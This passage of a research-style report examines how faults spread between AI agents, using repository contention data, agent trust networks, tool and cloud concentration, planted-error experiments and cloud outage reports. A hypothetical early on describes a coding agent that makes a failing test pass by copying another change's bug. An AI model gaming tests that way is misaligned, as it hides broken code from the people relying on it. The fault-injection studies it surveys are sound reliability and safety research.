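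A hypothetical example in the paper shows how a fault could cross such a link. One change to a billing program wrongly leaves out the last day of each billing period. A second change, still open, adds a function that counts the days in a period. When the agent working on the second change brings in the latest code, a test fails because the two functions give different results, and the agent makes the test pass by leaving out the last day as well. This is contagion because the second change now contains the same error, so undoing the first no longer repairs the program. It would have been a common-cause failure if the second change had only failed its tests until someone fixed the first.

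Suppose a fault crosses each link with transmission probability q. How far it spreads depends on κ, the average number of onward links it meets after following a link. A link is more likely to lead to a node with many links than to one with few, so κ is usually higher than the mean degree would suggest. If ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ the mean of the squared degrees,

κ = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩.

The branching ratio, qκ, reaches 1 when q = 1/κ, a value Russo calls the reference threshold. In the random graph of the earlier sections, κ equals the mean degree c, so the condition is the familiar cq = 1.

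Uneven linking can greatly lower the threshold. If ten open changes form a ring, with each sharing a file with its two neighbors, κ is 1 and the threshold is 100 percent, so a fault must cross every link to keep spreading. If one large change instead shares a file with each of the nine others, the mean degree falls from 2 to 1.8, but κ rises to 4 and the threshold falls to 25 percent. These thresholds apply to large random graphs with the same mix of degrees. In the second ten-change example, a fault can travel at most two links from its origin.

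Most repositories in the data have no threshold, either because no two changes contend (1,972 repositories) or because contention is too sparse for κ to be positive (287). Among the remaining 472, the median threshold is 56 percent, so in the median repository a fault would have to cross more than half of the links it meets to keep spreading. In about a third of the 472, κ is at most 1, and spread could not sustain itself even if every link transmitted the fault. Busier repositories have lower thresholds.

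| Repositories | Number | Median κ | Median threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a defined threshold | 472 | 1.80 | 56% |
| With at least 30 changes | 127 | 5.35 | 19% |
| With at least 100 changes | 29 | 13.3 | 7.5% |
| Most contended repository | 1 | 283.3 | 0.35% |

Thirteen repositories have thresholds below 5 percent, and they contain 42.5 percent of all the changes. Much of the work therefore takes place in repositories that look exposed, even though the typical repository looks safe. One coding-agent product wrote 95.9 percent of the changes in these thirteen, compared with 65.8 percent overall, so the concentration may reflect how people use that product more than it reflects coding agents in general.

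### What the thresholds leave out

Nobody has measured q, so nobody knows whether any of these repositories is above its threshold. Russo tried to estimate q from twenty pairs of contending changes by planting a fault in each and checking whether the repository's tests caught it. Only seven pairs reached the stage where a fault could be planted, and none gave a usable result. In three, the fault conflicted with the second change; in two, the tests were already failing; and two had no tests that would run. The method also replayed old changes, which cannot respond to a fault as the agent in the billing example did, so measuring that response would require live agents.

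Many of the links may transmit very little, since about 45 percent involve no code files, only documentation, configuration and similar files. In the most contended repository, 96 percent of contention involves documentation and automated-testing files, and counting only code files lowers κ from 283 to 25. Ten of the thirteen repositories still have thresholds below 5 percent when only code files are counted, so the finding that work is concentrated in low-threshold repositories is more reliable than the threshold of any one repository.

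Russo's network also leaves out the order of events, so it treats a fault that starts in an early change the same as one that starts in a late change. Suppose changes A, B and C modify the same file, and each is open just long enough to overlap with the next. If faults spread when a change merges into the main code, a fault that starts in A can reach B and then C, but a fault that starts in C can't reach A or B because they have already closed.

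Adding up seven months of links also makes the repositories look more crowded than they were. Some changes contended with as many as 731 others, but no repository had more than 139 changes open at once. If faults spread only at merging, one change could pass a fault directly to at most 138 others. The median peak across the 472 repositories was five open changes, which would make the limit four in a typical repository. Later changes could carry the fault further, but a threshold for sustained spread means little in a group of five. Agent fleets have grown since the data ended, and Cursor's later runs had several hundred agents working on one codebase.

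Failures could rise sharply in busy repositories without contagion, because reviewers who receive more changes than they can check let more faults through, whether or not the changes share files. Russo proposes comparing repositories with similar review capacity but different thresholds, which nobody has done yet. Shared blind spots could also explain the rise, since more than 98 percent of the links join two changes by the same product.

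The most relevant question for the hierarchical result is whether modules in the code contain faults. Nested folders make a repository one of the clearest hierarchies that agents work in. Russo examined 134 repositories with at least 30 changes each, expecting κ to be lower where folders were deeper and where changes spread over more top-level folders, and higher where more files sat outside any folder. κ was lower where folders were deeper, but it was higher where changes spread more widely, and files outside folders made no detectable difference. The results therefore did not support the idea that modular structure limits contention, but the test covered only the folders that agents' changes had touched and is too narrow to rule the idea out.

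A single overall κ can also hide a densely connected module. In one of Russo's constructed examples, a tenth of the changes each contend with three others from the same tenth, and the rest form isolated pairs. The overall κ is 0.5, which suggests that no fault could sustain itself, but a fault can spread through the dense tenth once q exceeds 0.5. The modules in these repositories probably overlap instead of nesting, because changes that touch the same file at the same time are all linked to one another, and a change that touches several files belongs to several such groups.

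### Trust links on the Pilot Protocol

The Pilot Protocol is a network for encrypted messages between agents. Two agents can communicate only after they have set up a trust link, so a map of these links shows which agents may communicate. It does not show which agents actually do, or which ones need others to keep working. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* maps the trust links between 626 agents as of 11 February 2026. The largest connected component contains 65.8 percent of the agents, and the paper presents this as evidence that the network is near the percolation threshold.

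The inference is wrong for a random graph, where the giant component holds 65.8 percent of the nodes at a mean degree of 1.63. The agents' mean degree is about 5, or about three times as high.

Allowing for uneven degrees puts the network even further from the threshold. κ equals the number of connected triples (an agent together with two of its partners) divided by the number of links. The paper's counts of 13,168 triples and 1,567 links give a κ of about 8.4. The paper calls these triples "open", but its clustering ratio of 0.384 is consistent with 13,168 only if that number counts all triples, open and closed. A large random graph with these degrees would keep its giant component until about 88 percent of the agents had failed at random.

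Fragmentation better explains why the largest component contains far fewer than the 99 percent of agents expected in a random graph. Of the 214 agents outside it, 66 have no links to others and 148 are in 37 small groups, the largest with 36 agents. On average, 37 percent of the possible links between an agent's partners exist, compared with less than 1 percent in a random graph of the same density. These links join agents already in the same group, so they don't connect separate groups. Agents also often trust others that registered at about the same time, which would tend to produce separate groups.

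An operator would respond differently to a network near a threshold than to a fragmented one. Near a threshold, losing a few agents anywhere could break up the network. A fragmented network may have a robust core, with some groups that were never attached to it. Adding a single link to the 36-agent group would raise the largest component to 71.6 percent.

The map is a single snapshot published by the company that runs the network. It does not cover whether the groups nest, and it omits the registry that all 626 agents share. The registry assigns the agents' addresses and relays the exchanges that set up trust, so if it went down, agents could not form new trust links, however well connected they already were.

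### How production systems nest their agents

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) used source code to compare eleven agent systems, most of them for coding, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Nine of the eleven can create sub-agents, one of them only through an extension. In nearly all of these, a parent agent hands tasks to workers and collects their results.

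The resulting trees are often shallow. Mistral Vibe allows only one level of sub-agents. Hermes has the same limit by default, and OpenCode prevents sub-agents from creating their own unless the user permits it. Claude Code and OpenHands allow deeper nesting. The study did not measure how people use these settings, but a user who keeps the defaults in Hermes or OpenCode gets two levels of agents. By comparison, Shekhtman and Havlin simulated six levels of nested modules.

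In these trees, a sub-agent can depend on its parent, or a parent on its sub-agent. In Claude Code, stopping a parent stops its sub-agents, but stopping a sub-agent leaves the parent running. In Mistral Vibe, the parent waits until its sub-agent finishes, so a sub-agent that hangs holds up the parent.

Links between workers are less common. In several of the systems, a worker returns only a summary or a final answer to its parent, so the group is a hub with spokes rather than a densely linked module. But Hermes has a mode in which separate workers coordinate through a shared database, and in Mistral Vibe a sub-agent shares its parent's scratchpad. A false statement could spread through shared storage like this to workers that never exchange messages.

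Business systems appear to add more shared parts. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* recommends a design with a registry of tools, several kinds of memory store, and a gateway that checks every action with outside effects. If the gateway is a single service, every agent that takes such actions depends on it. The paper draws partly on vendors' descriptions of their own products, so it is better evidence of what vendors advise than of what customers run.

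The layout of the agents also affects the services they run on. In *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems*, Lamagna, Cabellos and colleagues (2026) had four agents discuss tasks while sharing one small language model, and ran each of three layouts 500 times. In the first layout, the agents spoke one at a time. In the second, a star, they answered a central agent in parallel. In the third, a full mesh, they all exchanged messages with one another.

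On average, the star sent the model about as many requests per second as the one-at-a-time layout did. But 55 percent of its requests arrived within 50 milliseconds of the previous one, and up to four were in progress at once instead of one. The median response time rose from 4.9 to 8.7 seconds, although longer requests probably caused part of the increase. Lamagna and colleagues set up the server to avoid saturation. On a server with less capacity, a supervisor that starts many workers at once could slow down every other group using it, even if the groups have no links to one another.

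### Tools, cloud services and model providers

Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) collected 78,302 likely servers and 16,165 code repositories that appear to use them. It matched configuration files to servers and identified 5,138 pairs, each consisting of a repository and a server that the repository lists.

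These data are not yet enough to estimate a percolation threshold. A configuration file shows that an agent may use a server, but not whether it does or whether it would stop working without it. Tounoussi and colleagues have also not yet checked how many of the matches are correct. Their dataset could still help identify servers that many projects share, which would be good candidates for sources of common-cause failures.

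Even listing an application's tools can be difficult. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 applications that use MCP servers. Most list their servers in a file, but the file has no standard name, and no package manager tracks these dependencies as one would for ordinary software libraries. By default, the language model selects which tools to call while it runs. Only 37.2 percent of the applications require a person to approve a call first, so a faulty answer from a tool often reaches the agent without anyone seeing it. A complete list of declared tools could also miss some links. Russo notes that agents meant to be isolated have exchanged messages through a shared package store.

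Large web companies have better records of their own software. Winchester, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity at Scale*, analysed two weeks of calls between 64,751 microservices at Alibaba. Microservices are small programs that call one another to complete a user's request. The median service had two callers, but one had 13,030, or 19.2 percent of the others. Meta's system has a similar shape, and one of its roughly 18,500 services has 14,084 callers.

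The services at Alibaba do not form neatly nested groups. The median service took part in nine of the system's functions, and one service took part in about half of all functions. The links also change from minute to minute. The service with the 26th-highest number of callers over the two weeks ranked 4,809th in an average minute. As with Russo's repositories, a map of all links over a long period can show a much denser network than exists at any moment. Agent fleets may come to resemble these systems as they grow, but no published data show that they do.

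Most AI agent deployments depend on a few model providers. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) cite another source's figure that three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments. This implies that the largest provider serves more than a quarter. Trout and colleagues warn that a defect at one provider could cause losses for many policyholders at once, and they advise insurers to exclude these losses for now. Such a defect corresponds to the shared shock in Nagaraj and Lee's model, which does not depend on how the agents are linked.

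Tool servers may be even more concentrated. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to contact 179 servers on the public internet and reached 76. Of these, 65 were on Cloudflare's network. Two servers picked at random from the 76 would be on the same network about 74 percent of the time.

The sample probably exaggerates the concentration. Of the 76 servers, 56 came from Smithery, a registry that hosts its own servers. If all 56 are on Cloudflare's network, only 9 of the 20 from the other registry are. Even then, a Cloudflare failure could affect nearly half of this small group.

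### The hierarchical model's assumptions

These measurements make it possible to check the main assumptions behind Shekhtman and Havlin's result, at least roughly.

| Assumption | What the measurements show | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Links inside a module are random | Agent software builds trees, trust links cluster tightly, and a few microservices have thousands of callers | No |
| Modules at the same level are equal in size | The trust network has one component of 412 agents and 37 small groups; one repository received 8,911 changes, while 59 percent received one or two | No |
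| Nodes depend only on partners in the same lowest-level module | Agents in different groups share model providers, tool hosts and data stores | No |
| The network is very large | No repository had more than 139 changes open at once, and the trust network has 626 agents | Only the largest microservice systems come close |
| Nodes with top-level links fail first | None of the datasets records which nodes failed, or when | Unknown |

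Unequal modules are the least serious problem, because the network would still split when its last bridging node failed. Only the size of the drop would change.

The arrangement of links matters much more. In the 55-agent fleet, six links join the orchestrator to the supervisors, an average of 0.22 top-level links per agent. With that average, the model predicts that the groups separate after about 20 percent of the agents, or eleven, fail. In the actual tree, the failure of the orchestrator alone separates them, because all six links lead to it.

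Dependencies between modules can turn a staged breakup into total collapse if they run both ways, so the prediction could be too optimistic. But most of the shared dependencies described here run one way: the agents depend on the service. A common-cause failure is therefore more likely than a cascade back and forth.

Most of these networks are so small that any remaining threshold would be gradual. Of the systems measured, only Alibaba's and Meta's are large enough for sharp transitions, and neither of the studies that measured them looked for nested modules.

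Maps cannot settle the order of failure, so the random order of ordinary crashes remains a reasonable starting assumption until incident records show otherwise.

### Reliability in a tree

For a chain of command, a simple calculation is more useful than the hierarchical model. Suppose a worker in the 55-agent fleet can work only when it, its supervisor and the orchestrator are all up, and each is up 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. The worker can then work 0.99³, or about 97 percent, of the time. The orchestrator is down 1 percent of the time, which stops every worker. For about another 6 percent of the time, the orchestrator is up but at least one supervisor is down, which idles at least one group of eight workers.

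In a tree with L levels, where each agent is up a fraction a of the time, the average share of workers that can work is a^L. With three levels, this is 86 percent if a is 0.95, 73 percent if a is 0.9 and about 13 percent if a is 0.5. The share falls smoothly as a decreases, with no threshold for sudden collapse. A tree with infinitely many levels does have a percolation threshold, but it determines whether any chain of command survives all the way down, not what share of workers do. Extra levels reduce reliability somewhat, and ten levels at 99 percent would leave workers available about 90 percent of the time.

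Sudden losses still happen in such a fleet, but they come from the failure of one agent that many others need. Better reliability makes these losses rarer but not smaller. A standby orchestrator that takes over at once would cut full stops from 1 percent of the time to 0.01 percent, if the two orchestrators fail independently. If both run on the same model service, and that service is down 1 percent of the time, the whole fleet still stops at least 1 percent of the time, however many standby orchestrators it has.

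## Controlled experiments on errors spreading between agents

Researchers plant an error in one agent of a small team and count how many others adopt it. This measures how often a fault crosses the links between agents, which a map of those links cannot show.

### Six agents on three networks

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao ran six copies of the language model grok-4.3 on 36 invented questions with two possible answers each. Every agent had a private source for the correct answer, with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. The researchers made one agent assert the wrong answer, and its neighbours received this claim with a stated reliability of 0.80. Agents that accepted the claim passed it on, and each agent decided only once. The researchers ran every question on a ring with two neighbours per agent, a denser network with four,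 and a complete network with five.

The first agent passed the error to an average of 0.67 neighbours on the ring, 1.33 on the denser network and 1.67 on the complete one. On all three networks, a third of the exposed neighbours accepted it. Extra links therefore spread the error by exposing more agents, without making each agent more likely to accept it.

The figure of one third follows from the experiment's design. The model chose the more reliable source in all 420 decisions. Only two of the six private sources, with reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.78, were less reliable than the false claim, and the researchers rotated the sources evenly through the positions. Niu and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following, not an estimate of how easily agents pick up errors.

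On 12 of the questions, the researchers let the error spread until it stopped. It reached 20 percent of the other agents on the ring and 33 percent on both denser networks. These results also follow from the design if the two susceptible agents were next to each other on the ring. In that case, when the error started at two of the six positions, agents that rejected the claim kept it from reaching either susceptible agent. With four neighbours per agent, the error always reached every susceptible agent, so a fifth link made no difference. An agent that rejects a claim here acts like a deleted node in percolation, although six nodes are far too few to have a threshold.

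### Links that improve accuracy and carry errors

Niu and colleagues also prove that the benefits and risks of links can be impossible to reconcile. Suppose each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers, and each answer is independently correct with the same probability, above one half. More neighbours make the vote more accurate, so an agent needs at least some number k* of neighbours to reach a given accuracy.

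Now suppose an agent that asserts an error exposes each neighbour to it τ times on average before correcting itself, and each exposure leads to adoption with probability a. If every agent has k neighbours, the branching ratio is aτk. On an irregular network, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links replaces k, and this eigenvalue is never smaller than the lowest number of neighbours any agent has. Every network that meets the accuracy target therefore has a branching ratio of at least

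aτk*.

If this product is 1 or more, no network is both accurate enough and below the threshold for contagion. If it is less than 1, a network where every agent has exactly k* neighbours meets both requirements, provided such a network exists.

In one example, 32 agents are each right 65 percent of the time, and reaching the 90 percent target takes at least 16 neighbours per agent. With τ = 0.12 and a = 1/3, 16 to 24 neighbours per agent will work. If a rises to 2/3, no number of neighbours works. If a falls to 1/6, even a complete network stays below the threshold.

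The conflict at the threshold disappears if each agent has a fixed total influence b to divide among its recipients. With d recipients, each receives b/d, so the expected number of adoptions is d × (b/d) × a = ab, whatever d is. Niu and colleagues prove that the branching ratio is ab on any network where every agent has at least one recipient. This could describe an agent that is limited to a few messages, but not one that writes to a shared file, because an extra reader does not weaken the file's effect on the others.

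The accuracy part of the theorem is probably too optimistic for agents that run on the same model, because they make some of the same mistakes. Their answers are not independent, so they would need more neighbours to reach the same accuracy, and the safe range would be narrower.

Simulations of the 32-agent example show that the threshold is blurred at this size. With a = 1/3, increasing the number of neighbours from 16 to 30 raised the branching ratio from 0.64 to 1.20, but the chance that an error would affect at least seven agents rose only from 5 to 20 percent. With total influence fixed and a branching ratio of 1.2, this chance still varied between 16 and 28 percent, depending on the number of neighbours.

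### Errors that start with a coordinator or a worker

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six software frameworks for agent teams, using three or four agents in each. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and counted the agents whose output relied on it. When they planted it at the team's entry point, every agent relied on it in five frameworks, and an average of 89 percent did in the sixth.

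In two frameworks where a coordinator hands out work, errors spread further when they started in the coordinator than in a worker. In LangGraph, an error planted in the coordinator affected 100 percent of the team, and one planted in a worker affected 9.7 percent. In CrewAI, the figures were 100 and 15.9 percent.

The figures for workers are surprisingly low, since one worker is 25 percent of a team of four. If they are average shares of agents, like the paper's other infection rates, then in at least 60 percent of the LangGraph runs the error did not take hold in the worker that received it. The supervisor may not have called on that worker in those runs. The comparison therefore mixes whether an error takes hold with how far it spreads afterwards.

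Even so, the position of the fault mattered more than the share of faulty agents, which was one in four in both cases. The share is enough to predict the damage in a large random graph with random failures, because no single node matters much, but in a team with a coordinator, every path between workers runs through the coordinator.

But the layout alone cannot explain the gap. If each link in a team of four transmits errors with the same probability q in both directions, an error reaches an average of 1 + 3q agents when it starts at the coordinator and 1 + q + 2q² when it starts at a worker, a difference of at most half an agent. The much larger gap in the experiment suggests that errors spread more easily from coordinator to worker than from worker to coordinator. This is plausible because workers follow the coordinator's instructions, while the coordinator can choose among the workers'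 results.

Suppose errors in the 55-agent fleet cross each link with probability 0.9 on the way down and 0.1 on the way up. These values are invented, and the calculation ignores shared files. An error that starts in a single agent, 1.8 percent of the fleet, then affects on average about two agents if that agent is a worker, about 12 if it is a supervisor, and about 45 if it is the orchestrator.

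Position also matters in much larger simulated populations. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated pairs of agents that try to agree on one of two words. After all the agents had settled on one word, the researchers replaced some with agents that always used the other. On a network of 10,000 agents with a few large hubs, the median share of replacements needed to change the whole population's choice was 3 percent when they occupied the hubs, 16 percent when they were placed at random, and 35 percent when they had the fewest links. On a network where agents had more similar numbers of links, the share ranged only from 6 to 15 percent.

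### Hierarchies, chains and flat teams

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared six systems of two to five agents on coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. They made one agent in each system faulty by rewriting its role or inserting errors into its messages. Performance fell by 5.5 percent in hierarchical teams, 10.5 percent in flat teams where all agents talk to one another, and 23.7 percent in chains.

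The ranking of the structures is more reliable than the sizes of their losses. Hierarchical teams did best with both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and with both ways of introducing errors. But the paper's conclusion gives the hierarchical losses as 12.1 and 9.2 percent for the two methods, which do not fit an average of 5.5 percent. The results may also exaggerate the advantage of hierarchy, because one of the two chains and one of the two flat systems ran only on coding, where errors did the most damage.

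Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same question. In one of the hierarchical systems, two agents debate and a judge decides. The protection therefore comes as much from comparing redundant answers as from rank. A supervisor that gives each worker a different task, as in the 55-agent fleet, has no second answer to compare.

The hierarchical teams were also tested only with a faulty worker, never with a faulty judge. In one flat system and one chain, Huang and colleagues moved the fault to the agent that gives instructions, and performance fell further. The chain's coding score was 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. This pattern agrees with the results from LangGraph and CrewAI, though the difference is much smaller.

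A larger comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), covered 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Its best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, while a central orchestrator limits this to 4.4-fold. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) treats these numbers as ratios of failure probability.

That reading is wrong, because Kim and colleagues define the two numbers in the revised version of their paper as estimates of the extra computation that coordination failures cause. They put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. A ratio of 17.2 would also be impossible on their workplace tasks, where a single agent fails 37 percent of the time, so the failure rate could be at most 2.7 times as high.

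The high figure for independent agents cannot come from contagion between them either, because they exchange no messages. A final step joins their answers without comparing them. The published success rates allow a more direct comparison of team designs on four of the six sets of tasks. The table gives each team's failure rate divided by that of a single agent, so a value below 1 means the team did better.

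| Task | Independent agents | Central orchestrator | Agents that debate as equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Web research | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Workplace tasks | 1.19 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Step-by-step planning | 1.92 | 1.66 | 1.55 |

A central orchestrator beat independent agents on all four task sets, but debate among equals beat the orchestrator on three. The type of task made a larger difference than the team design. The order reversed on a fifth set, command-line tasks, where teams with an orchestrator succeeded 19 percent less often than a single agent and independent agents succeeded 2 percent more often. Kim and colleagues planted no errors, so these results measure the overall value of teamwork and do not isolate how faults spread.

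Together, the experiments suggest that a hierarchy protects against faulty workers when an agent above them compares or checks their results. But the hierarchy also concentrates risk in the agents that give instructions, because other agents tend to act on their errors without checking.

### Agents that correct errors

Unlike a percolation node, an agent can reject an error or repair it later. Huang and colleagues tried to encourage this by telling every agent to challenge what it receives and by adding an inspector that reads and corrects every message. In a three-agent chain, a faulty coder lowered the coding score from 76.2 to 43.3. With both measures, the score rose to 75.0, recovering 96 percent of the loss.

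Planting an error sometimes improved the result. In one case, the inserted bug prompted another agent to ask for a correction, and the coder then fixed an older bug as well. Increasing the number of errors per message also helped some systems, because the errors became easier to notice. By contrast, in the contagion models described earlier, an extra faulty node can never reduce the damage.

Xie and colleagues found much less correction. In their experiments, the whole team usually adopted the error even when one agent was assigned to review. The two results are compatible because a reviewer can find a bug by reading the code, but may have no information that contradicts an outdated notice about a data source. A reviewer at the end of a chain also sees the error only after other agents have built on it, whereas Huang and colleagues' inspector checked every message in transit.

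Xie and colleagues fitted a model in which a faulty agent passes its error to each recipient with probability β per round and an affected agent recovers with probability δ. To calibrate it, they had teams of five agents pass on a meaningless codeword for five rounds. The fitted β was 0.37 when all agents read one another's messages, 0.67 with a central coordinator and 0.92 in a chain, so a value measured in one layout is a poor basis for predicting spread in another. Even at the lowest value, an error has a 90 percent chance of crossing a given link within five rounds.

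The fitted recovery rate was close to zero, but the agents had no reason to correct a codeword. The close match between the curves and the data is weak support for the model because each fit used two parameters to match only four later points.

In this model, an error grows at first if β times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links exceeds the recovery rate δ. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of checking messages in transit without changing any links. In a LangGraph team, a light version of the checks cut β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the final share of affected agents from 80 to 18 percent. A strict version cut the share to 4 percent. The fitted δ was zero in both cases, so the team was still above the model's threshold. For a short job, how fast errors spread matters more than whether they could keep spreading forever.

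They also report that errors do more damage when they are corrected late. An intervention at the second step came after 1.0 rounds of faulty output on average, and one at the sixth step after 3.9. But this measure counts the errors made before the intervention, so it would rise with delay even if agents accepted every correction immediately.

### Reported transitions in larger populations

Other researchers have looked for sudden changes in populations of agents. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports an abrupt transition in the spread of a social norm. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) reports cascades of very uneven size. The table compares these studies with the simulations by Passaro and colleagues.

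| Study | Agents | What spread | Reported pattern | Giant component measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 100 agents following fixed rules; separately, 8 to 100 agents on 22 language models | A norm | Sudden jump, in the rule-based agents only | No |
| Passaro and colleagues | 1,000 to 100,000 agents following policies extracted from four language models | A choice of word | Tipping point that depends on position | No |
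| Venkatesh and Cui | 8 to 512 language-model agents | Steps of reasoning | Many small cascades and a few very large ones | No |

In Lu and colleagues' simulations, agents met in random groups of three and could adopt the norm only when most of the group already had. When 5 percent of the agents started with the norm, 1.6 percent had it at the end, compared with 96.6 percent when 15 percent started with it. When 10 percent started with it, individual runs ended with either almost none or almost all of the agents having the norm. When agents met in pairs, the norm spread to about 91 percent of them even if only 5 percent started with it.

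Lu and colleagues conclude that the structure of the groups causes the jump. But the paired agents also followed a different rule, under which they had a 5 percent chance of adopting the norm at each contact with an agent that had it. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of group structure from that of needing several examples before adopting. Theorists also dispute the mechanism. *Loops, not groups* (2025) attributes abrupt jumps in group contagion to long cycles in the network.

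The runs on real language models did not test the jump, because they started with at least 25 percent of agents in favour of the norm, well above the simulated tipping point of about 10 percent. Under identical conditions, final adoption ranged from almost none to almost all depending on the model, so an operator could not predict it from the network alone.

Passaro and colleagues did not call a language model at each step either, but their policies had closely reproduced live models' behaviour in earlier work. Their tipping point is the smallest share of stubborn agents that changes the population's choice in at least half of the runs. It measures how hard a convention is to overturn while the network stays intact.

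Of the three studies, only Venkatesh and Cui's takes its main results from large teams of live models. They recorded 1.5 million interactions in which agents delegated, revised, contradicted or merged one another's work. The largest cascade had 1,320 steps. The size of the largest cascades grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 0.85, or about 34-fold from 8 to 512 agents, although the researchers also gave larger teams more work.

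Very uneven cascade sizes can be a sign that a system is near its percolation threshold, but other processes produce them too. In a large random graph at its threshold, the chance of an outbreak of size x falls as x^(−1.5). Venkatesh and Cui found a steeper exponent of about 2.2, and they attribute the pattern to agents' tendency to return to claims that have already attracted attention. They also measured cascades of activity, much of it useful, rather than cascades of faults.

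They found that merging, the step where agents combine separate lines of work, became rarer relative to other activity as cascades and teams grew. Their measure of it fell from 0.21 to 0.07. If agents rely on merging to notice conflicting results, errors may go uncorrected for longer in a large fleet than the small-team experiments suggest.

The Pilot Protocol's trust network has a measured giant component, but *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* does not test what happens when agents fail.

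### No removal of agents tier by tier

Searches in late 2026 found no experiment that removed agents tier by tier. Venkatesh and Cui included tree-shaped and hierarchical teams of up to 512 agents, but kept all of them running. To clean their data, Lu and colleagues deleted 66 percent of the accounts from a map of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. They chose accounts whose behaviour looked like that of coordinated bots, and did not select by tier.

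The experiments with planted errors are too small to show stages. Most used two to six agents in one or two tiers, so removing the top tier would mean removing a single agent. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) ran 500 tests, but its main experiment used chains of only two or three agents. Planted errors may also spread differently from natural ones, since researchers choose the wording and starting point. Several experiments used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which are much weaker than the models of late 2026, so current agents may catch more errors.

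The 55-agent fleet would be large enough for a useful first test. Stopping the orchestrator and all six supervisors removes 13 percent of the agents. If every worker needs both its supervisor and the orchestrator, this stops all 48 workers, while seven random failures leave about 32 able to work on average. But if the groups can coordinate through shared files, most of the 48 should keep working after the top-down removal, though in separate groups, as the theory of staged breakup predicts. Counting the tasks each group finishes would show which description fits.

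## Observed outages of cloud and AI services

When a cloud service that AI agents run on has a large outage, the provider usually publishes a report on what broke and in what order. Researchers can use these reports to check whether the damage came in steps that match the tiers of a real system. Google, AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft each published such a report on a major outage in 2025 or 2026.

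### One fault everywhere at once

Google Cloud runs in separate regions, each with its own copy of Service Control, a program that checks whether requests to Google's services are authorised and within their limits. On 12 June 2025 all the copies failed together. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's full report.

Google had added new code to Service Control two weeks earlier, one region at a time. The gradual rollout did not reveal the fault because the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere. Services built on Google Cloud then also failed because they could not get authorisation, according to ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring service.

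This was a common-cause failure that then moved up the service stack. Dividing the system into regions gave little protection because the same data reached all of them. Google had released the code in stages, but not the data.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. As Cloudflare (2025) explains, a change to database permissions put duplicate entries into a file that helps detect bots. The file grew past a size limit, and the software that routes traffic crashed across the network. Cloudflare produces a new file every five minutes, and at first only part of the database had the change, so good and bad files alternated. The whole network kept recovering and failing, although none of its links had changed.

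Services that needed the routing software failed next, including a storage service and a login service. ThousandEyes lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected. If the outage reached the interfaces that agents use as well as the companies' websites, an agent that could switch between the two companies' models may have lost access to both.

Customers on an older version of the routing software saw no errors, but all their visitors got a bot score of zero. Sites that block bots would therefore have turned away many real people. This software would still count as working in a connectivity model.

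### A chain of dependencies

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with DynamoDB, a database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to an interaction between two copies of a program that updates the database's internet address. AWS runs several copies to protect against failure. One copy was running late and wrote an old address plan over a newer one. The other then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the database with no address.

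| Service | Trouble began (Pacific time) | Trouble ended | What the service lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 11:48 pm, 19 October | 2:40 am, 20 October | Its address |
| EC2 (new virtual servers) | 11:48 pm, 19 October | 1:50 pm, 20 October | DynamoDB, then the capacity to clear backlogs |
| Network load balancers | 5:30 am, 20 October | 2:09 pm, 20 October | Network settings for new servers |
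| Lambda (runs small programs) | 11:51 pm, 19 October | 2:15 pm, 20 October | DynamoDB, then enough servers |
| Redshift (data analysis) | 11:47 pm, 19 October | 4:05 am, 21 October | DynamoDB, then replacement servers |

DynamoDB was down for less than three hours, but the last Redshift customers waited more than 28 hours for service to recover. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout. Agents on those servers could have kept working if they didn't need DynamoDB, new servers or an affected load balancer.

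This outage began as one of the four kinds of failure, the loss of something other services depended on, and became another, overload, during recovery. The damage came in steps, but they followed the order in which services depended on one another. According to AWS, the later failures did not bring DynamoDB down again, so this was also not the back-and-forth cascade of interdependent networks.

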